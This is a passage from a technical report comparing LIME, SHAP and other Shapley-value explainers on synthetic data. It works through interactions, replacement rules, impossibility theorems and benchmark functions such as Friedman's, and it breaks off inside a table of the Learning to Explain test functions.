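# Comparing LIME, SHAP and other Shapley-value methods at finding the important variables in synthetic data with interactions

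## What the comparison tests and why synthetic data are used

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Both start from a trained model, say one that predicts house prices from size, location and age, and give each input a score for its part in the prediction. One way to test whether those scores are right is to generate data from a formula the researcher wrote, train a model on the data, and see whether each method ranks the important variables highest.

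### Explainers and their scores

In this report, a variable is one input column of a data table, which many papers call a "feature". An explainer is a method that scores the variables of a trained model, and an attribution is the score it gives one variable. The *Methods Overview* chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning calls such methods "post-hoc" because they are applied after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree.

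LIME and SHAP work on almost any model because they only require changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes, without access to the model's internals. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case being explained and takes its scores from that model. SHAP bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it.

For this comparison, the form of a method's output matters more than how it is computed. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model and one row of data and returns one weight per variable. With ten variables, it returns ten weights, with no separate weight for the interaction between any two variables.

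Scores of this kind are local, meaning that they explain one prediction, such as the price of one house. Global scores describe the model or the data as a whole. Analysts often make global scores by averaging the absolute values of local ones over many rows, and some Shapley methods compute a global score directly. Local and global scores can differ a good deal. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) uses a test function equal to 3·x1 when x2 is above 0.5 and to zero otherwise. Changing x1 changes the output in a row where x2 is 0.9, but not in a row where x2 is 0.2. The right local answer therefore varies from row to row, while a global ranking gives one answer for all rows.

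### Nonlinear and non-additive

People often confuse linear and additive functions, but the difference determines how hard a test is. A linear function is a constant plus a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. An additive function is a constant plus a sum of one-variable functions, which may be curved, so linear functions are a special case. A function that is not additive contains at least one interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

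Three small functions separate the cases. The last two columns give the change in output when x1 rises from 0 to 1.

| Function | Linear? | Additive? | Change when x2 = 0 | Change when x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + 2·x2 | yes | yes | +1 | +1 |
| sin(x1) + x2² | no | yes | +0.84 | +0.84 |
| x1·x2 | no | no | 0 | +1 |

In the second row, the effect of x1 follows the same curve whatever the value of x2. In the third row, the effect of x1 depends on x2, so it can't be stated without giving the value of x2.

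Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, turns this into an exact condition. Differentiate the function F with respect to xj and then with respect to xk. The two variables interact if the result differs from zero for at least some inputs, or in symbols if

E[(∂²F / ∂xj ∂xk)²] > 0,

where E is the average over the inputs. For the first two functions in the table the mixed derivative is zero everywhere. For x1·x2 it is 1. If xj interacts with no other variable, the function splits into a part that depends on xj alone and a part that does not depend on xj, and Friedman then calls it additive in xj. A function can be additive in one variable and not in the rest: x1·x2 + x3² is additive in x3 only. Interactions can also involve three or more variables, as in x1·x2·x3, which no sum of functions of fewer variables can reproduce.

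There is a version that needs no calculus, and *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) derives it. Pick two values for each of the two variables, hold everything else fixed, and compute the output at the four corners: f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). Any additive function gives zero. The product x1·x2 gives 1. A single non-zero result proves an interaction, whereas a zero proves nothing about other corners. (Oh's function gives zero whenever both chosen values of x2 lie above 0.5.)

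It can be hard to tell by looking at a formula whether it is additive. The product x1·x2 is not additive, even though it is a straight line in x1 when x2 is fixed. sin(x1 + x2) is not additive either, though it looks like one smooth curve. Additivity also depends on the scale of the output. *Local MDI+* (2025), a paper on explaining tree-based models, generates yes-or-no outcomes by passing a formula through the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum that is additive before that step is no longer additive in the resulting probabilities.

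### Why real data cannot settle the matter

In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) give an example of LIME and SHAP disagreeing on real data. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex and ticket class. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. For that prediction, LIME scored sex highest in absolute size (0.41), then age (−0.16), then class (−0.03), while SHAP scored age highest (0.41), then class (0.24), then sex (−0.09). The signs are also opposite on all three variables. That could happen if one set of scores referred to death and the other to survival, but it would not explain the difference in order.

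The passenger list can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because nobody knows the formula that governed survival on the *Titanic*, if there was one, or knows in advance what the forest learned from the records. Even if experts could work out the formula, they still wouldn't know what the forest had learned. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), on heat maps for image classifiers, points out that a network may rely on shortcuts a person would never think of. A model that recognises birds may be using the background, and an explanation that highlights the background would then be correct.

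Researchers have tried to evaluate explainers without a known answer, by checking whether they agree or whether their results seem plausible. But two methods can share a mistake, and Oh notes that agreement alone cannot show that either is faithful to the model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites fieldwork in a corporate data-science team where project managers judged a model useful because certain variables with high importance scores matched their business intuition, which doesn't show that the scores were faithful to the model.

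A third substitute is to measure internal properties of the explanation, such as how well it reproduces the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families, and several studies that found many popular metrics unreliable. The paper attributes this unreliability to the lack of an outside reference and compares the problem to judging a clustering without knowing the true groups.

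Synthetic data supply the missing reference because the researcher decides which variables affect the outcome. Suppose a researcher fills ten columns with random numbers and computes the outcome as x1·x2 + x3 plus some noise. That formula is the true function, and x1, x2 and x3 are active variables because they appear in it. If x4 is absent from the formula and independent of every other column, it is a null variable and deserves no credit. If x5 is also absent but correlated with x1, it is a proxy, and whether it deserves credit is debatable. If an explainer ranks x4 above x3, either the explainer or the model is wrong. The model may be at fault because, as *XAI-Units* (2025) warns, an imperfectly trained model is not guaranteed to follow the formula behind its data.

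Liu and colleagues describe two further advantages of synthetic data. They stress control, since a researcher can raise the correlation between two columns without changing anything else and see how this affects the explanations. They also point out that some reference scores require the model's average output given particular values of some variables. A real table may have few or no rows with those values, but a researcher who knows the distribution can compute the average exactly.

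Columns of random numbers don't resemble real tables, which limits what tests on synthetic data can show. *Local MDI+* compromises by keeping the input columns of real datasets, with their natural correlations, and simulating only the outcome. Even then, success on a one-line formula is weak evidence that an explainer will succeed on hospital records. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust an explainer on harder problems if it cannot find three active variables in a formula this short.

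### The procedure in five steps

Most comparisons of this kind follow the same course, and each step forces a decision.

1. Choose a function and inputs. The researcher decides which interactions to build in and whether the input columns are correlated.
2. Train a model on the generated data. The researcher decides which kind of model to use and how accurate it must be before its explanations are worth scoring.
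3. Run the explainers. The researcher decides their settings, above all which values replace a variable when the method treats it as unknown.
4. Fix the reference ranking, that is, the order of importance that counts as correct. The researcher decides what "important" means, and whether the true function or the fitted model is the authority.
5. Score the result. The researcher decides which errors count: a missing active variable among the top k, a wrong order, or scores of the wrong relative size.

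When the reference ranking comes from the true function, step 4 does not depend on step 3, and it is prudent to write the ranking down before looking at any output. Importance usually has more than one defensible definition, and a researcher who chooses one after seeing the output can pick the one that suits a favourite method.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) carry out and report all five steps in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. They use four functions. The first is linear. The second counts each variable only when it is positive, and the third adds linear, squared, sine and absolute-value terms, so both are nonlinear but additive. The fourth adds products of pairs of variables, so it contains only interactions. The inputs are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs. Six learning methods are trained on 200 or 1,000 rows with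 10 or 50 variables. The functions, correlations, row counts and variable counts give 48 combinations, and the study draws 50 new training sets for each.

For step 3, they run three measures of global importance, one of them a Shapley method. For step 4, they use the formula to compute the exact value each measure is meant to estimate, and they list the active variables. For step 5, they check separately whether the right variables ranked highest, whether the order was correct, and whether the relative sizes of the importance values were correct.

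Yasenov and Adams-Cohen hold the importance measures fixed and compare models, whereas a comparison of LIME and SHAP holds the model fixed and compares the measures. The setup is otherwise the same, so readers should check which part a study varies. A good score in the first kind of study reflects the quality of the model.

### Why interactions are the hard case

In an additive function, each variable has its own term, so the contribution of x1 is well defined. Explainers can still differ in scale or sampling, but Gosiewska and Biecek expect LIME and SHAP to give similar results on additive models. When x1 interacts with another variable, the two share a term, and the separate contribution of x1 is no longer well defined.

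Another chapter of Molnar's textbook, *Feature Interaction*, gives a numerical example. A model predicts a price of 150,000 for a small house in a bad location. A big house in a bad location costs 100,000 more, and a small house in a good location costs 50,000 more. If the model were additive, a big house in a good location would cost 300,000. Suppose it costs 400,000. The extra 100,000 appears only when the house is both big and in a good location. An explainer with one number for size and one for location has to include this amount somewhere, but the four prices don't determine where.

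In the *Titanic* example, the order in which variables are considered changes how much importance each one receives. Besides LIME and SHAP, Gosiewska and Biecek used Break Down, a method that fixes the boy's characteristics one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. When class is entered before age, second class lowers his predicted chance of survival by 6.6 percentage points and age raises it by 81.2. When age is entered first, age raises it by 26.6 points and second class by another 48, the largest increase from any of his characteristics. Both orders give age and class a combined effect of 74.6 points but divide it differently between them.

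A variable can have no predictive value on its own but be essential in combination with another. For example, if the outcome is x1·x2 and the inputs are independent and centred on zero, the average outcome is zero whatever the value of x1, so x1 alone does not help to predict it. The same is true of x2, but together they determine the outcome completely. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen make this point about their products-only function, in which every variable has zero importance if importance means predictive value on its own, but the active variables have positive importance under their other definitions.

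This leaves the reference ranking itself open to dispute. In *Shapley Sets*, Sivill and Flach (2023) consider x1 + 2·x2·x3, with independent variables that average zero, at the point where all three equal 1. The first term contributes 1 and the product contributes 2. The Shapley value splits the product evenly, so all three variables tie at 1. Yet setting x2 or x3 to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x1 to zero lowers it by only 1. Sivill and Flach accept that the tie makes sense as an account of how much each variable contributed to the prediction, but object that it misdescribes how the model behaves when a variable changes. Scoring the tie as an error in a benchmark therefore means judging variables by the effect of changing them rather than by their contribution to the prediction. Sivill and Flach propose giving x2 and x3 a single joint score, which avoids the dispute but no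 longer ranks the two variables separately.

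## How each method scores a variable that interacts with others

LIME and SHAP both replace some of a row's values and turn the resulting changes in output into scores, but they treat interactions differently. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, describe all such methods by what replaces a value and how the method summarises the results, and either choice can change how the variables rank.

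### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which is based on the idea that a complicated model may be close to linear near a single row even if it is far from linear overall. LIME explains a row in four steps.

1. Perturb: generate many altered copies of the row.
2. Query: compute the model's output for each copy.
3. Weight: give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original row and σ is a width that the user can set. Distant copies count for little.
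4. Fit: fit a linear model with few variables to the outputs, using the weights. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the model being explained, the sum runs over the copies z, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K variables. They choose the K variables with the Lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares. This matters in a benchmark, because if K is smaller than the number of active variables, LIME must leave some of them out. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a model may be so nonlinear, even close to the row, that no linear model describes it faithfully. They suggest checking how well the linear model fits the copies.

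The default LIME software for data tables first cuts each variable into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, as *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains. For each copy, it picks a bin at random for every variable, then draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin. For each variable, the linear model receives only a 1 if the copy's value lies in the same bin as the original value, or a 0 otherwise. The weight of a copy depends only on how many variables have changed bin.

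With binning, the coefficient for x1 estimates how much higher the output is when x1 lies in its present quarter of the data than when it lies in another quarter, rather than a slope. Two rows that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a set of structured descriptions of explainers, adds that binning before sampling makes the copies resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, which the weights then partly correct.

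The binned version mostly works well on additive functions. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a variable's coefficient depends only on that variable's own term, and that a variable the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, again apart from sampling noise. But binning can also give an active variable a coefficient near zero. In one of their experiments, the model is linear and the inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10. When they used five bins instead of four and explained a row in the middle of the range, all the coefficients fell to nearly zero, whatever the true slopes. The average of the middle bin equals the average of the other four, so there was no difference for LIME to measure.

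Without bins, LIME's coefficients are close to the model's slopes at the row being explained, a result that Garreau and von Luxburg credit to Agarwal and colleagues. In another 2020 paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for linear models even binned coefficients are proportional to the slopes, but they note that in general binning removes the obvious link between coefficient and slope.

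### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value starts from a value function v, which gives the worth v(S) of every subset S of players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the increase in worth at the moment of joining. The amounts depend on the order, as they did for Break Down in the *Titanic* example. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. For player j among d players it is

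φj = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. The second is what j adds to them.

Shapley-value methods explain a prediction by treating the variables as players in a game, and each method must define a value v(S) for the model's output when only the variables in a set S are known. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the variables in S. This is the average output when no variables are known and the prediction when all are known, so the SHAP scores add up to the difference between the two.

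Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores, plus a base value, add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the row gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a variable's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever the other inputs, its score does not fall.

The theorem specifies how to divide the worth for a given v, but not which v to use, so two programs can both compute Shapley values and produce different results.

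There is a more intuitive way to see what happens to interactions. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, split the function into a constant, a part for each single variable, a part for each pair, and so on. Each part contains only what the smaller parts leave unexplained. The Shapley value then gives every variable its own part in full, half of each pair part it belongs to, a third of each three-way part, and so on. A single SHAP score thus mixes the variable's separate effect with its shares of the interactions. (Shapley interaction indices report joint effects separately.)

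### The product x1·x2 at one point

In this example, the fitted model has learned the function x1·x2 perfectly, so any disagreement comes from the explainers. The inputs are independent and have mean zero. The row to explain has x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5, which gives an output of 1.5.

SHAP needs the worth of four subsets:

- No variable known: v = E[X1·X2] = 0.
- Only x1 known: v = 3 · E[X2] = 0.
- Only x2 known: v = 0.5 · E[X1] = 0.
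- Both known: v = 3 · 0.5 = 1.5.

Whichever of x1 and x2 joins first adds 0, and the other then adds 1.5. Each variable's SHAP value is its average over the two orders, (0 + 1.5)/2 = 0.75, and the two values add up to the output of 1.5.

Four copies placed symmetrically around the row are enough to show the result for LIME without binning. The copies have equal weight because they are all equally far from the row.

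| x1 | x2 | Model's output | Output of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 5 |

The average output is 1 when x1 is 2 and 2 when x1 is 4, so the coefficient of x1 is 1/2 = 0.5. For x2, the average output is −1.5 when x2 is −0.5 and 4.5 when x2 is 1.5, so the coefficient is 6/2 = 3. LIME therefore ranks x2 first, with a coefficient six times that of x1.

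The same result holds for any symmetric set of copies. Write x1 = 3 + u and x2 = 0.5 + v, where u and v are the perturbations. Then

(3 + u)(0.5 + v) = 1.5 + 0.5·u + 3·v + u·v.

The interaction term u·v is uncorrelated with both u and v under symmetric sampling, so the linear fit leaves it in the error. The fitted value in the table therefore differs from each output by exactly 1.

LIME and SHAP are both right here because they measure different things, a distinction Sivill and Flach also make. LIME's coefficient measures the effect of changing a variable, here by a little, and SHAP measures the variable's contribution to the prediction. A small increase in x2 raises the output six times as much as the same increase in x1, because the slope for x2 is the value of x1. But knowing only one of the variables leaves the expected output at its average, so SHAP gives them equal scores.

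Multiplying each LIME coefficient by the variable's value gives 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and 3 · 0.5 = 1.5. For a linear function with zero-mean inputs, this would reproduce the SHAP scores exactly, since Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP then equals the slope times the distance from the mean. For the product, the two scores tie, as they do in SHAP, but the amounts differ from SHAP's. They add up to 3, twice the output, because each contains the whole interaction.

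Raw coefficients also depend on units. Suppose someone records x2 in units a tenth of the size, so that 0.5 becomes 5. Its coefficient falls from 3 to 0.3 and x1 ranks first, but the SHAP scores stay at 0.75. Ranking variables by LIME coefficients therefore requires putting the coefficients on a common scale first.

Default LIME, with its bins, gives yet another result. Suppose both variables are distributed symmetrically around zero. Let m1 be the average of x1 within the bin that contains the row's value, and m2 the same for x2. The four bins average zero together, so the other three bins average −m1/3 and −m2/3. Let w be the factor by which the weight falls for each variable that changes bin. The weighted average of x2 over all the copies is then m2 · (1 − w)/(1 + 3w). The coefficient of x1 is the average output when x1 stays in its bin minus the average output when it leaves:

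(m1 + m1/3) · m2 · (1 − w)/(1 + 3w) = (4/3) · m1 · m2 · (1 − w)/(1 + 3w).

This expression is symmetric in x1 and x2, so both variables get the same coefficient, whatever the width of the weighting. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for products gives the same result. Whether LIME reports a six-to-one difference or a tie therefore depends on one software setting, and readers of a benchmark need to know which setting was used, not only that it used LIME.

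| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| LIME without bins | 0.5 | 3 | x2 first |
| LIME without bins, coefficient times value | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| LIME with default bins | (4/3)·m1·m2·(1 − w)/(1 + 3w) | the same | tie |

SHAP's tie is also fragile, because it depends on the means of the inputs. If x1 has mean 1 instead of 0, knowing only x2 gives an expected output of 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, while the other three worths stay the same. The score of x1 becomes (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and the score of x2 becomes (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. The function, the row and the unbinned LIME coefficients of 0.5 and 3 are unchanged, but SHAP now also ranks x2 first.

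### What replaces an unknown value

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so the software has to fill the gap. Lin and colleagues distinguish three common rules:

- Baseline replacement inserts one fixed value, such as the variable's mean.
- Marginal replacement, which many papers call "interventional", inserts values from a background sample of data rows, without regard to the values already known, and averages the outputs.
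- Conditional replacement averages over values that are likely given the known ones. If height is known and weight is not, a tall person gets the weights of tall people.

Using a fixed baseline instead of marginal replacement can change the score even when the function has only one variable. Suppose the function is x1², x1 = 1, and X1 has mean 0 and variance 1. A baseline of 0 gives x1 a score of 1 − 0 = 1, while marginal replacement gives 1 − E[X1²] = 0.

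Marginal and conditional replacement give the same scores when the variables are independent, as in the product example, but differ when variables are correlated. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional expectation, but they assume independence to simplify the computation, which turns it into marginal replacement. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most common implementation uses marginal replacement.

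The difference appears when one variable is a proxy for another. Suppose the model is f = x1, which ignores x2. Both variables are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The row to explain is x1 = 1, x2 = 1.

| Known variables | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

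The two rules differ only in the expected output when x2 alone is known. Under marginal replacement, knowing x2 doesn't change the expected output, because the software fills in x1 from the whole background sample. Under conditional replacement, x2 = 1 makes a high x1 likely, and the expected output is 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0 under the marginal rule. Under the conditional rule, x2 gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4 and x1 gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. A null variable gets zero under both rules because it carries no information about any other variable.

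If the goal is to audit the model's formula, a variable the model ignores should get no credit. The argument against marginal replacement is that it feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with a child's weight, and bases scores on the model's output for them. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal. The models f = x1 and g = x2 then give identical predictions on every real row, but marginal SHAP gives all the credit to x1 for f and to x2 for g. Conditional SHAP gives each variable half the credit in both models. Enouen and Liu describe this as a choice between the algebraic structure of the model and the statistical structure of the data. Lin and colleagues note that estimating conditional distributions, which conditional SHAP requires, is more complex and more prone to error.

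Default LIME is a marginal method. It draws each variable separately, so its copies don't preserve the correlations in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out. LIME therefore gives a proxy that the model ignores a score of zero, up to sampling noise. LIME and conditional SHAP differ both in how they replace variables and in how they summarize the model's outputs, so a difference in their rankings on correlated data could come from either.

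Correlation and interaction together can produce scores that are hard to read. Return to x1·x2 at (3, 0.5), now with standard normal inputs whose correlation is 0.5. The average output is 0.5. Under marginal replacement each variable gets 0.5, still a tie. Under conditional replacement, knowing that x1 = 3 leads one to expect x2 = 1.5 and hence an output of 4.5, while knowing only that x2 = 0.5 leads one to expect 0.125. The scores are

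- x1: [(4.5 − 0.5) + (1.5 − 0.125)]/2 = 2.69,
- x2: [(0.125 − 0.5) + (1.5 − 4.5)]/2 = −1.69.

Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the gap between the prediction and the average. But where the other rule scores x1 and x2 equally, the conditional rule gives x1 a clearly higher score and x2 a negative one, even though raising x2 would raise the output. The negative score makes sense only if it is read as meaning that x2 was lower than expected from x1.

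### Ways of computing SHAP

The exact formula needs every subset of variables. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets and fifty have about 10¹⁵, so software usually approximates.

The simplest approach draws random orders of the variables and averages what each variable adds. Lundberg and Lee propose Kernel SHAP as a more economical alternative. It uses the same kind of weighted linear regression as LIME, on copies of the row in which some variables keep their values and the rest count as unknown. What makes the coefficients come out as Shapley values is the choice of weights. A copy that keeps s of the d variables gets the weight

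(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With ten variables, a copy that keeps one variable has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy that keeps nine. A copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME gives little weight to copies that differ from the row in many variables, whereas Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer model evaluations than random orders for similar accuracy.

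Kernel SHAP works on any model. Tree SHAP is for tree-based models, so both *midr* (2025), a paper on a rival way of decomposing predictions, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) class it as model-specific.

These methods all compute Shapley values, and with the same value function and enough computation they should agree. Changing the replacement rule changes the quantity they compute, so more samples will not remove the resulting difference.

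### Global versions

There are three common ways to turn Shapley values into one ranking for the whole dataset. They differ in how they define the worth of a set of variables.

Mean absolute SHAP, the average of |φj| over many rows, measures how far a variable typically moves the prediction. It doesn't use the true outcomes, so a variable that makes the model's predictions worse can still score highly.

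SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) measures how much a variable helps the model to predict. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the worth of a subset S as the model's expected loss when no variables are known minus its expected loss when only those in S are known. The loss can be any measure of prediction error, such as squared error. A variable's SAGE score is its Shapley value under this definition of worth. It equals the average, over all rows, of the variable's SHAP scores for the loss instead of the prediction. The definition uses conditional replacement, so a variable that the model ignores can get credit. In practice, Covert and colleagues sample from the marginal distribution, which brings the scores closer to how the model uses the variables.

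Shapley effects come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect the output of a calculation. The worth of a set of variables S is the variance in the output Y that those variables explain, Var(E[Y | X_S]). If the model is the best possible and the loss is squared error, SAGE with conditional replacement gives the same values, because the reduction in expected squared error then equals the explained variance.

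These definitions can rank the same variables in opposite orders, even with no sampling or modelling error. For example, if the function is x1·x2 + 0.5·x3 and the inputs are independent standard normals, x1 and x2 each have a SHAP score of x1·x2/2 in any row, with an average absolute value of about 0.32. The score of x3 is 0.5·x3, with an average absolute value of about 0.40, so mean absolute SHAP ranks x3 first. Shapley effects rank x3 last, because they divide the product's variance of 1 equally between x1 and x2, giving each 0.5, while the variance of 0.5·x3 is only 0.25. The rankings differ because the product is small in most rows and very large in a few, and variance squares the values, which gives those few rows much more influence.

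### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can tell from a score how the model behaves near a row, for example whether the output would rise or fall if x1 increased. Their answer applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. It is linear, in their sense, if each variable in a model that is a sum of one-variable functions gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. LIME does not have both properties, but marginal SHAP does, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the row.

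The theorem also assumes that the variable is continuous around the row and that some of the background distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement on the model class.

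Under these assumptions, for any two local behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", no rule based only on the score can tell them apart better than a coin toss if it has to work for every model in the class. Formally, the rule's rates of correctly identifying each behaviour add up to at most 1.

The proof starts with a function of one variable. Completeness requires its score to equal the output at the row minus the average output. We can change the function away from the row until the average gives any score we want, while leaving it unchanged near the row, so any local behaviour can occur with any score. Linearity extends the argument to several variables. The function x1² shows how the score can differ from local behaviour, since its marginal SHAP score at x1 = 1 was 0 although its slope there is 2.

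This failure happens because the score depends on the model's behaviour far from the row. Interactions do not cause it, since the constructed models are additive.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often the theorem's worst case occurs, using neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They asked whether raising a variable would raise the output on average, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain slopes did much better on some tabular tasks, which fits the product example because both the questions and LIME's coefficients are local. They also show that querying the model directly can answer such questions. For a model whose output cannot change too fast, checking ten variables for sensitivity with about 20,000 evaluations gives no false alarms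 and detects over 90% of real effects.

Even when the theorem applies, SHAP correctly gives each variable's share of the gap between a prediction and the average. The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, for which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result but say it would need a different proof. It also does not apply to classes of models too simple for the construction, such as linear models, where SHAP scores do reveal the slopes.

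Enouen and Liu later proved that SHAP scores are enough to answer every question about the functions in a class if and only if none of those functions contains an interaction. This is consistent with the additive counterexamples above because Enouen and Liu treat each variable's SHAP score as a function over all possible rows, while Bilodeau and colleagues give the user the score for one row. For an additive function, the scores for all rows trace out each variable's curve, and a single score gives only one point on it. Based on their proof, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if that model is less accurate than the original.

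Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, return to explanations of a single row but apply a weaker test. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other rows that the row's prediction alone would have allowed. Marginal SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, including additive models built from such trees, but passes when the depth has a fixed limit. It is therefore informative in benchmarks that use shallow trees, though an informative explanation can still rank the variables in the wrong order.

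## Test functions and how much interaction they contain

LIME and SHAP disagreed on x1·x2 because that function is a pure interaction. Several popular benchmark functions contain much less interaction, and some contain none. A short calculation gives the amount of interaction in a function, and is worth doing before running any explainer.

### Measuring the interaction in a formula

When the inputs are independent, the variance of the output splits exactly into a part for each variable, a part for each pair, and so on. The part for x1 alone is Var(E[Y | x1]), the variance of the average output as x1 changes. Dividing it by the total variance gives x1's first-order Sobol index. The total Sobol index also counts every interaction involving x1, so a gap between the two indices means that x1 interacts with other variables.

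In the product of two independent variables with mean zero, neither variable has any predictive value on its own. Both first-order indices are therefore zero and all the variance comes from the interaction, as Selbæk and Hammer prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026).

This makes any method that looks at one variable at a time fail. A partial dependence curve plots the average output as one variable is set to each value in turn, and here it is flat. An analyst who first removes variables with no individual effect would discard both active variables before running any explainer.

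The result depends on the inputs as well as the formula. If x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their means are 0.5, and each variable has an effect of its own. These two effects have a combined variance of 1/24 and the interaction has a variance of 1/144, so the interaction's share of the total variance falls from 100% to one seventh.

Correlation has a similar effect. For standard normal inputs with correlation ρ, the average output given x1 is ρ·x1², a U-shaped curve, and x1 alone explains 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the variance, or 40% at a correlation of 0.5 and 90% at 0.9. The partial dependence curve stays flat because it averages over all values of x2 regardless of x1. A benchmark that correlates the two variables in a product may therefore be easier than the uncorrelated version, at least for a method that learns from one variable at a time.

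### Friedman's function

A common choice for a mixed function is Friedman's:

10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5,

with independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only x1 and x2 interact. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, write the last term as −5·x5, which leaves the variance shares unchanged but reverses the sign of any local score for x5.

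| Variable | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.195 | 0.272 |
| x2 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| x3 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| x4 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| x5 | 0.086 | 0.086 |

The interaction in Friedman's function accounts for only about 8% of the variance, so an additive model could explain the rest. Both interacting variables also have large effects of their own, so a method can easily find them without detecting the interaction. Palar and colleagues compared several global measures on this function, including mean absolute SHAP and one based on partial dependence, and they all produced essentially the same ranking. Success on this function is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions.

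The function is also a poor test of whether a method ranks the variables in exact order of importance, because x1 and x2 tie by symmetry and the shares of variance due to x3 and x5 differ by half a percentage point.

A smaller function that Palar and colleagues take from Goldstein and colleagues separates methods much better. The output is 0.2·x1 − 5·x2, plus 10·x2 whenever x3 is above zero, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. The slope of x2 is −5 in half the rows and +5 in the other half, so it averages to zero. The interaction between x2 and x3 produces more than 99% of the variance, yet the measure based on partial dependence ranks x1, the least important variable, first, with a score of 0.116 compared with 0.003 for x2 and 0.010 for x3.

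### The four functions from *Learning to Explain*

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced four functions that later papers have reused. Each has ten inputs and a yes-or-no outcome. The formulas give the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two labels. All inputs are independent standard normals, except the variable that controls the switch.

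| Function | Log-odds | Active variables | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | x1·x2 | x1, x2 | 63% |
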